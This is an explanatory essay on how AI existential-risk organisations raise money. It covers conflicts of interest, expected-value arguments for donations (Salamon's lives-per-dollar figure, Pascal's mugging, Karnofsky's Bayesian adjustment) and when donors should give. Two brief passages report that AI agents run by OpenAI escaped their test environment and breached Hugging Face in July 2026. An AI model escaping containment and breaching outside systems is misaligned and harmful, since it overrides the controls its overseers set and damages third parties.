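# Urgency, funding needs and fundraising in public advocacy about transformative AI

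## Who warns about AI, who pays them, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some researchers, company executives and campaigners believe it could also cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its future, and they call either outcome an existential risk. Most AI risk organisations, meaning the nonprofits, campaigns and research groups that study, warn about or try to reduce such dangers, depend on donations. Readers therefore often see the warning and a request for money together, sometimes on the same page.

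### The warning and the bodies that give it

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released the best-known warning about AI, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field and its donors by Campos and Schiff, reports that hundreds of professors and the chief executives of the top AI companies signed it. The worry behind the statement developed at two research institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers there held that it would be extremely hard to give an AI system goals that reliably match human values, and that AI abilities might at some point rise very fast. If both are true, a system that outperforms people at every kind of thinking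 could arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. A rival school gained influence from about 2015. Its leading figures, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected slower progress and an easier technical problem. They also warn about AI, though some of them set out to build it.

How widely AI researchers share the worry depends partly on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers gives a median answer of 5% in 2023 for the chance of extinction or something similar, though one of the four wordings produced 10%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the questions, objecting that their framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Even this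 basic figure comes from an organisation partly funded by donors who worry about AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2025) lists $250,000 in 2022 for one of AI Impacts' surveys from the FTX Future Fund, an offshoot of a cryptocurrency exchange, and $341,000 in 2023 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. None of this makes the 5% wrong, or makes someone who gives that estimate a zealot.

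Forecasters give much higher odds to milder disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 70%. An industrial accident can kill 50 people, so these figures lend little direct support to claims about extinction.

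The organizations that warn about AI do different kinds of work. Research institutes develop the arguments and do much of the technical research. MIRI is the oldest, and MIRI (2025) put its spending for that year at about $7.1 million. Evaluators test AI companies' systems and report what they find. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a hub for software developers. OpenAI then called in outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Public campaigns address voters and officials. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk and the prize-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed.

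AI-focused super PACs, which may raise and spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates, faced their first general election in the US midterms of November 2026. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by these committees, including $44.4 million by those critical of the industry. Gage distinguishes groups that fear a catastrophe from "AI populists", who care mainly about who controls the technology, so not all of the $44.4 million was existential-risk money. AI company executives also warn about products that their companies build and sell. Their financial interest could encourage or discourage such warnings, since alarm may make the product sound powerful or frighten customers.

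### Where the money comes from

Small donors have given from the start, but they now supply a minor part of the total. In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That averages a little over $5,000 each, which is small only in comparison with the larger gifts. SFF added $1.6 million through a matching grant, which adds a set sum for each dollar others give, up to a limit. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 donors had given.

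Foundations give much more. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of its grants through their own foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's founders were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar, and many other AI risk donors come from that movement. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Totals for the whole field depend on what one counts, but the 2026 figure is larger than the combined total that the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest based largely on best guesses, projects for the other funders it lists. By comparison, SFF gave about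 $34 million in 2025, about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Founders and employees of AI companies may soon give more than the foundations. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than global health or animal welfare.

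Companies also give in their own name. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network backs candidates who want binding rules for leading AI developers, according to Gage. OpenAI's money is harder to classify because the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists nothing from the foundation for AI safety in 2025 and a guess of $250 million for 2026.

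Government funding is the hardest to put a current figure on. The UK announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it funded by Open Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defended philanthropy's role to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that state AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that a body like Redwood, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an obvious reason to think so, but the size of the grant suggests he is right about Redwood.

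Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, at first to speed up the arrival of highly capable AI. It changed course around 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might destroy humanity. It relied on a small circle of private donors and on public appeals. Soares (2015), then its executive director, announced that its summer 2015 fundraiser, the largest it had run, raised $631,957 from 263 people. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that year. Open Philanthropy began its AI programme in 2016 and had made $330 million in grants through it by 2023. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August, and closed in November when FTX went bankrupt. One estimate put all spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million; Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than a hundred times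 as much in a year. With Anthropic's listing, many of the next donors will be people who became rich by building AI.

### What a conflict of interest is

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a US Institute of Medicine committee in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever a person's role obliges them to put first. For someone who warns the public about AI, it is presumably giving an accurate account of the danger. Secondary interests include income, career, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate in themselves. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect, so promising not to be influenced by money doesn't remove it. Pointing out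 a conflict in this sense is a comment on the person's circumstances, not their character, though in everyday speech the term is close to an accusation.

Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, is a lean in the judgement itself, whatever the cause. An unpaid volunteer who has felt certain of doom since school may be badly biased without having a conflict of interest, while an evaluator whose funding creates a conflict may still get every result right. The OECD (2003), in its guidelines for public officials, also distinguishes conflict of interest from corruption, treating a conflict as a risk that can lead to corruption if nobody manages it. Once a private interest has compromised an official's work, the OECD prefers the terms misconduct, abuse of office or, in some instances, corruption. It also has a separate category for "apparent" conflicts, where an interest looks as if it could sway an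 official but could not. The Institute of Medicine committee found talk of merely perceived conflicts confusing, because outsiders can rarely see anyone's motives. The committee's view seems the better one for AI warnings, since donors and voters are outsiders.

The field has plain examples of financial, personal and intellectual interests. The simplest is a financial one: in 2015, Soares told readers that it was "a critical moment in the field of AI" in the same post that asked them for money. His organisation's income depended on readers agreeing with him, though he may have been both right and sincere.

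An interest can be personal, as with Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, who each led OpenAI's safety team at different times and wrote an influential paper together. Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic. Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that later incubated an organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. If Christiano evaluated an Anthropic model, he would be judging a former colleague's product.

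An intellectual interest is a stake in having been right. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI safety "have aged really well". Anyone who backed an unfashionable idea ten years ago would like to see it proved right, even with no money at stake.

Scholars disagree about whether an intellectual stake is a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that it is not, and offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict. First, a person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but nobody can shed their training. Second, a conflict pushes in a predictable direction, as when sponsored studies favour the sponsor, while a scientist can win fame on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can affect far more than one person's work, as when an industry's money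 biases a whole literature. Friendships and family ties meet the first two tests, so Bero and Grundy count them as conflicts, though the effects seldom spread far. They also worry that claims of intellectual conflict can be abused, citing an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees in which every exclusion of an expert for an "intellectual conflict" led to a decision that favoured industry.

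*Understanding "interests"* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that a definition of interests grounded in the history of ideas should include motives other than money, as Adam Smith, Bentham and Weber all recognised. A Scottish judge went further in 2005, in a smoker's suit against Imperial Tobacco that Bero and Grundy describe. He considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the unpaid ones who had devoted their careers to the subject.

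Bero and Grundy's narrower usage is more practical. If every conviction were a conflict of interest, everyone who knows anything about AI would have one, and the term wouldn't distinguish anyone. Income and friendship therefore count as conflicts of interest, while conviction is better treated as a possible source of bias. This distinction is harder to maintain for an AI risk organisation than for a laboratory, because its researchers' convictions and income favour the same conclusion. If MIRI's researchers came to think the danger was small, they would lose their donors, probably quite soon.

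Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judges by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It also considers what is at stake, how many people could be affected, and how accountable the person is. MIRI's budget is tiny compared with an AI company's. But its discretion is about as wide as possible, because there is no standard method for estimating the chance of extinction. Its accountability is also weak because, as Campos and Schiff point out, extinction can happen only once, so there are few or no cases to learn from. An AI company that vouches for the safety of its own products would do no better on these criteria, and it has far more money at stake.

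The committee said that rules on conflicts of interest serve two purposes, protecting the judgement itself and sustaining public confidence in it. For AI risk organisations, these purposes raise the questions of whether the need for money changes what they say about the danger and whether it affects how much people believe them. The answers can differ, since an honest and accurate warning may still fail to persuade people who have noticed the donate button beneath it.

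## The argument that a small donation could have an enormous effect

One argument leads directly from the warning to the donate button. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, even a tiny cut in its probability is worth a great deal, so a modest gift that pays for such a cut might do more good than the same money given to an ordinary charity. The calculation multiplies three terms:

*value of a gift = dollars given × reduction in the probability of catastrophe per dollar × what is at stake*

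The result is an expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A gift that saves 80 people "in expectation" will almost certainly save nobody, but it has about one chance in 100 million of saving all 8 billion people alive, which averages out to 80.

Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. If $1 billion lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at $12.50 each, and a $1,000 gift would save 80. If it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each life would cost $12,500, and the $1,000 gift would save less than a tenth of a life in expectation. A donor who could save a life for $5,000 through a health charity should prefer AI safety in the first case and the health charity in the second.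 The two options would be equally cost-effective if $1 billion lowered the risk by 0.0025 percentage points.

Nobody has measured which of these cases is closer to the truth. A health charity can compare deaths in villages with and without its programme, but no such comparison is possible for extinction. The donor knows the first term of the formula and can look up a minimum for the third, but has to guess the second, so the decision depends on that guess.

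### From "astronomical waste" to eight lives per dollar

The third term can be far larger than 8 billion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in getting there means that a vast number of lives worth living are never lived. He concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, should still care more about reaching that future safely than about reaching it quickly, because extinction would lose all of it and a delay only a small part.

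Counting those future people makes the estimated cost of saving a life far lower. If the future could hold a trillion times as many people as are alive today, the cost per life in the pessimistic case above falls from $12,500 to about a hundred-millionth of a dollar. Donors who accept this reasoning will find almost any work against extinction very good value, but those who count only people now alive have to look more closely at what the money achieves.

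The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, used this reasoning in its fundraising. In 2010 its *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* addressed people interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as maximising the expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar. A year later the Institute quoted one of its donors, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, calling donations to it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

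The best-known figure comes from Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute and gave the closing talk at its 2009 Singularity Summit. A listener set down her assumptions in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong:

- an 80% chance that people eventually build advanced AI, if nothing else destroys humanity first
- an 80% chance that such an AI, without safeguards, would kill everyone
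- a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work makes the difference

These multiply to 7.7%, which Salamon treated as 7%. Seven percent of the roughly 7 billion people alive is about half a billion lives. She then divided by the effort required and told the audience that $100, or half a day of work, would save about 800 lives. At that rate, saving a life costs about 12.5 cents, a hundredth of the cost in the optimistic case above.

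A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine about technology and society, misread the 7% in Salamon's calculation as the chance of the world ending, when it was the chance that current work would prevent that. Salamon's first two figures put the chance of an AI catastrophe without safeguards at 64%.

The weakest part of the estimate may be its implied total cost, which got little attention. At eight lives per dollar, saving half a billion lives would cost about $60 million, and that would have to cover all the work needed. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 alone. By the talk's arithmetic, that is nearly three times the amount needed to achieve the whole 7%, which is hard to believe.

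Salamon warned her listeners not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that a more gradual development of AI would make it perhaps ten times worse, which would still be extraordinary value. Soon afterwards, in a question-and-answer session with Yudkowsky on LessWrong, a prospective donor with $1,000 asked why the money should go to the Institute and not to the SENS Foundation, which supports research on ageing. Yudkowsky left the question to his colleagues, and Salamon "very crudely" put the Institute's work at eight current lives per dollar, plus a far larger number of potential future ones. She added that $1,000 could buy nearly a month of a research assistant's time.

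When a critic brought the figure up again in 2013, some defenders replied that the talk had estimated the value of work on AI risk in general, not of gifts to the Institute. Salamon's answer to the donor undercuts that defence. She gave a better response herself, writing that the issue now looked more complicated to her, that her estimate was lower "though still high", and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

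Some supporters thought the number was less extreme than it sounded. Saving eight lives out of 7 billion per dollar means cutting extinction risk by about one in a billion per dollar. The Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, so at that rate a second budget of the same size would have cut the risk by about one in 1,600. That is a bold claim for a small charity, but not a ridiculous one when stated this way. However, restating the number adds no evidence for it. It shows only that people have poor intuitions about very small probabilities, which is a reason to distrust those intuitions whether people accept the claim or dismiss it.

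Another LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, bases its estimate on the cost of research papers. Suppose that 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade a fraction R of AI researchers to take safety seriously, that each paper costs C, and that the chance of anyone building an advanced AI is A. If an AI built without care is certain to kill everyone, and the risk falls in proportion to the share of researchers persuaded, a dollar reduces the risk by A × R / (100 × C). With round numbers of 50% for A, 10% for R and $50,000 for C, a dollar would save 80 of today's 8 billion people, ten times Salamon's figure. The cost of a paper can be measured, but the value of R is no better grounded than the 30% in the talk.

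The listener who recorded Salamon's assumptions also argued that a gift that helps in one possible world could do harm in another. The post assigns a 20% chance to a world in which intelligence turns out to be conceptually clean, and 60% to one in which it is messy and depends on context. Salamon's 7% applies to the clean world and contributes 1.4%. More pessimistic figures for the messy world give about 3%, which contributes 1.8%. But this second term could be negative, because safety research designed for clean AI might discourage the research that a messy world needs. Multiplying four hopeful percentages does not account for that possibility.

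### Pascal's mugging and Karnofsky's adjustment

Yudkowsky had already described how this kind of reasoning can go wrong. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if the listener refuses. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a listener who multiplies the probability of the threat by the number of deaths may still conclude that they should pay, because the stranger can always name a larger number. If the listener gives the threat one chance in a trillion, the stranger can threaten far more than a trillion people. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. Yudkowsky presented the story as an unsolved problem for theories of rational choice and did not recommend paying.

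Holden Karnofsky co-founded the US charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic. He had met many people who argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he answered that donors should shrink a rough estimate towards what they would have expected without it.

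He illustrated this with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the overall average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70, and most people would also choose the second beer.

For charities, Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. The donor starts with a prior, which is a belief about how much good a gift usually does. It has the shape of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σp. An estimate e then arrives for one particular charity, and its error follows a second bell curve with standard deviation σe. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a new expectation:

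*posterior mean = (m/σp² + e/σe²) / (1/σp² + 1/σe²)*

Each figure counts in proportion to its precision. Suppose a typical gift does 1 unit of good, give or take 1, and an appeal claims 1,000 units, give or take 1,000. The top of the fraction is 1 + 0.001, the bottom is 1 + 0.000001, and the answer is about 1.001. A claim to be a thousand times better has raised the donor's expectation by a tenth of one per cent. If the estimate is more precise, the result changes a great deal:

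| Error on an estimate of 1,000 | Expected value after adjustment |
|---|---|
| ± 1,000 | 1.001 |
| ± 100 | 1.10 |
| ± 10 | 10.9 |
| ± 1 | 500.5 |

Karnofsky applied the formula to the mugger. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of size X is so rough that its error is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as the claim grows beyond 1. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Many people who think they are being cautious instead assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and multiply its value by the remaining 0.01%. For a claim of a million units, this gives 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives a millionth of a unit.

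He trusted the informal objections more than the formula. If donors fund whatever has the highest estimate, nobody gains by checking the estimates. Charities also have a strong incentive to say they work on the most valuable problem and to leave out details that might lower their estimate. This matters for AI risk organisations because they can claim the largest stakes of all and their results are unusually hard to check. Even in global health, where data exist, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates.

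Amodei mostly agreed. In the comments he warned of a "dangerously seductive quality" in the language of expected value, because caveats get lost once the numbers are written down. He also doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between a charity fighting extinction and one fighting poverty. The existential risks he took seriously in 2011 were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

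### Objections to the adjustment

The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the effective altruist group Giving What We Can, accepted that a charity with a very high estimate is probably less good than it looks, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky was attacking badly calculated expected values, not the idea of maximising them. He also denied that a normal or log-normal distribution was the right prior for cases like the mugger.

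His second point greatly affects the numbers. Under a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the prior probability that any charity achieves 1,000 units is a decimal point followed by more than 200,000 zeros. A donor who starts with this prior has effectively ruled out an exceptional charity before seeing any evidence. Many real quantities, such as the sizes of fortunes or earthquakes, have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve predicts.

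In a crude example, one charity in 1,000 achieves 1,000 units and all the others achieve 1. An assessor always recognises the exceptional charity but also mistakes 1% of the ordinary ones for it. A charity that passes then has about a 9% chance of being exceptional, and its expected value is about 92, not 1.001. If the assessor wrongly passes half of the ordinary charities, the expected value falls to about 3. Karnofsky's near-total dismissal of large claims therefore depends on the bell curve, but his advice to care about the quality of the evidence does not. He maintained that most of his argument would survive a different distribution.

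Pascal's mugging can also return if the prior has heavy tails. Some theorists hold that a rational prior should favour hypotheses that are simple to describe. Laws of physics that permit gigantic payoffs take hardly more words to state than laws that permit only small ones. The probability of a payoff may then fall more slowly than its size grows, in which case the largest imaginable claim dominates every decision. Nobody in this debate produced a prior that everyone else accepted.

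Steven Kaas made the fullest reply on behalf of AI risk charities, in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. He argued that Karnofsky's toy examples used extreme priors, and that these priors were what turned existential-risk charities from good ideas into bad ones. Karnofsky replied beneath the piece that he had always agreed with its title. In his view, the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He objected to charities whose main appeal is that there might be even a chance of such a benefit.

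That exchange resolved much of the disagreement. The rest was mostly about how to compare AI risk charities with others. One participant observed that if humanity may have a huge future, ordinary good works also affect it, since a healthier or better-governed society today will influence what comes later. The astronomical third term then multiplies both sides of the comparison. Work aimed directly at preventing extinction might still be more valuable, but not necessarily by many orders of magnitude.

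### Karnofsky's case against funding the Singularity Institute

GiveWell's readers had been asking about the Singularity Institute for some time. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that he knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to the Institute's president. By 2012 he had read most of what the Institute had published. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), posted on LessWrong, he declined to recommend the charity and wrote that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating.

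The Institute planned to work out how to give a superintelligent AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals that fit reasonably well with what people want. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a system would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He quoted the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, who pointed out that after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing.

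Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it calculates routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do. He used "agent" for software that would calculate the best action and then carry it out. He expected most future AI to work as a tool, because nearly all software did, and complained that the Institute simply assumed AI would be an agent. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would ignore the Institute's safety theory too.

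Finally, Karnofsky found the Institute's scenario too specific, because it required a sudden jump to general superintelligence before more limited AI had changed the world enough to make today's theories obsolete. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger. That would make the formula's second factor probably zero and otherwise negative, so enormous stakes could only make a donation look worse.

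His doubts about the organisation were a separate matter. A donor could share all of the Institute's beliefs about AI and still hesitate over these:

- The Institute had published a great deal without clearly answering his main objections, or winning impressive endorsements of its specific views.
- It had avoided tests of its own ability, such as building something commercially useful, while its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational.
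- Its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training, with few publications on the core problem.
- In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky called reducing extinction risks a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that committed donors put their money aside in a fund until better organisations appeared. He argued that donors should not support a charity just because it is the only one working on a problem. He also noted that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the Institute rejected the "even a chance" argument, though supporters kept making it to him.

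After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the Institute was going through comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's response in the Institute's favour.

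A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's longer *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* raised a fundraising problem peculiar to this charity. The Institute could use manipulative techniques if it wanted only to raise as much money as possible, but it also wanted to make people more rational, and it could hardly do that while relying on appeals that work best on people who reason badly.

Yudkowsky defended the focus on agents. He had argued in an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quoted, that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it must plan how to gather knowledge and search for answers. In his 2012 reply, he added that people can judge a route on a map far more easily than they could judge a superhuman system's plan for the world. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and attributed some of the remaining disagreement to deep differences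 in worldview connected with Pascal's mugging.

AI companies now sell agents in large numbers, and the systems that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were agents, contrary to Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the norm. But developers train these systems on vast amounts of text and feedback rather than writing a goal into them by hand, which supports his suspicion that the Institute was working on the wrong form of the problem.

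Karnofsky's funding verdict did not last either. He later helped found Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy said it had "strong reservations about MIRI's research" but cited other considerations for making the grant. MIRI's *Top Contributors* now lists Open Philanthropy first among recent donors, with $15.9 million in total, almost three times as much as the next donor.

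### When the claimed probabilities are not tiny

Many people in the field reject the comparison with the mugger. On the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander answered the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had criticised the case for AI charities as a bet on tiny odds and 10^54 future people. Alexander agreed that such a bet would be poorly founded, because nobody can tell whether a charity cuts the risk by one part in 10^17 or by a fraction dozens of orders of magnitude smaller, and with stakes that large the answer depends on which it is. But he said that the AI risk movement does not depend on this argument or use it very often.

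The early record fits Alexander's description less neatly, because Karnofsky often heard the "even a chance" version from supporters. Salamon's calculation does fit it. Every probability in the calculation is at least 30%, and their product is 7%. The inputs are guesses, but that is a more ordinary fault than Pascal's mugging, and better evidence could in principle correct it.

A donor's share of a programme can be tiny even when the programme has a decent chance of working. If $1 billion has a decent chance of lowering extinction risk by a percentage point, each of the million people who give $1,000 contributes very little. That small contribution is no more suspicious than one vote in an election or one taxpayer's share of a flood barrier. The mugger's threat is improbable as a whole, and would remain so however many victims paid five dollars. An AI risk charity resembles the mugger only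 if its whole programme has a negligible chance of achieving anything. Karnofsky believed roughly that about the Singularity Institute in 2012, but for reasons specific to that organisation.

The appeals of 2025 and 2026 rely much more openly on high probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's fundraiser that year started from much the same belief. Such appeals seldom put a dollar figure on a life. Karnofsky's criticism may have contributed to the change, or it may simply be that people who expect disaster within a few years can make their case without appealing to 10^54 future people.

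Leaving out the price avoids false precision, but it also leaves donors with no figure to compare or to check later. A high probability of disaster does not supply the missing figure, because cutting the risk from 95% to 94% saves as many people in expectation as cutting it from 5% to 4%. If the danger is so great that hardly anything could avert it, a gift may achieve less than it would in a safer world. An AI risk organisation today can probably tell a donor what $1,000 will buy in salaries, reports or meetings with legislators, but how much any of those lowers the chance of extinction is still a guess, as it was in 2009.

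## Why donors are told to give now

A donor who accepts the argument for giving could donate today, or invest the money and donate a larger sum in ten years, when it may be too late to help. AI risk organisations usually recommend giving today, and much of their case depends on short timelines, meaning forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon.

### When waiting pays

Suppose that invested money grows at a rate r each year, and that each year brings a chance h that money stops being useful. That could happen because the catastrophe has occurred, because someone has removed the danger, or because governments and companies have already made the decisions that mattered. On average, a dollar kept for a year then does as much good as (1 + r)(1 − h) dollars given today, so waiting pays only if

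*(1 + r)(1 − h) > 1*

At r = 7%, a common assumption for the long-run return on shares, the donor breaks even when h is about 6.5%. By waiting a year, a donor who puts h at 3% gains about 4 cents on the dollar, while one who puts it at 20% loses about 14 cents.

People usually forecast AI in dates, but a date can be converted into a yearly chance. If there is an even chance that money becomes useless within T years, and the yearly chance stays constant, waiting is worthwhile only if the investment doubles in less than T years. At a 7% annual return, doubling takes a little over ten years.

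| Even chance that money is useless within | Yearly chance h | Return needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| 2 years | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 50% | 100% |

In November 2026, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, about fifteen months away, if nothing slowed development. If money stops being useful on that date, a donor would need a return of about 74% a year to justify waiting, which no ordinary savings plan offers.

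AI company shares sometimes grow fast enough to justify waiting. A donor whose shares double in a year breaks even by waiting if h is 50%. If this donor and an ordinary saver both put h at 30%, waiting a year turns the saver's dollar into 75 cents' worth of good and the shareholder's into $1.40. The formula therefore favors giving now for the saver and waiting for the shareholder, even though they agree about the danger. News of rapid AI progress can also raise both h and the share price, so the people most alarmed by it may have the strongest financial reason to keep their shares.

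Shares that doubled last year may not double again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person consulted cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. For shares that would otherwise double twice, a 10% chance of such a loss lowers the average outcome only from 4 times the starting value to about 3.6 times. But Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case a crash would hit many of the field's funders at once. Another reply was that this might not matter much, because money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled.

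The formula can help a donor decide when to give, but not which charity to give to. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist working on lung disease, reasoned that if superintelligence came soon and went badly, nobody would be left to help in 2040, and that if it went well, nobody would need the help much. ScienceMon therefore wanted to give aggressively to global health straight away. An AI risk organisation that appeals to short timelines still has to show that it can use the money better than a malaria charity.

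People also disagree about whether money will lose its use when AI becomes very capable. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, discusses why donors might spend on AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If AI systems can do a researcher's job cheaply by then, a dollar will buy far more research than it does now. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that humans would already have lost influence in such a world. MacAskill's argument depends on a period in which AI is good enough to do the work and people with money still have some control over what happens. Nobody knows whether there would be such a period or how long it would last.

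### Other donors, and the time it takes to spend money well

The simple formula treats every dollar as equally useful. In practice, the first million given to a neglected problem probably does more than the hundredth, so it matters what other donors will do. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as total giving rises, and total giving grows at a rate g, the condition for waiting becomes

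*(1 + r)(1 − h) / (1 + g) > 1*

If a shareholder expects their shares to double in a year and puts h at 20%, a dollar kept for that year is worth $1.60, ignoring other donors. If total giving triples over the same year, the dollar is worth 53 cents.

Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, makes this argument with larger numbers. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of one year's philanthropic funding now. If the donor waits until the billion has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other people hope to give, also held in AI shares, will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total. The growth raises both amounts by the same factor, so it doesn't offset the arrival of other donors' money.

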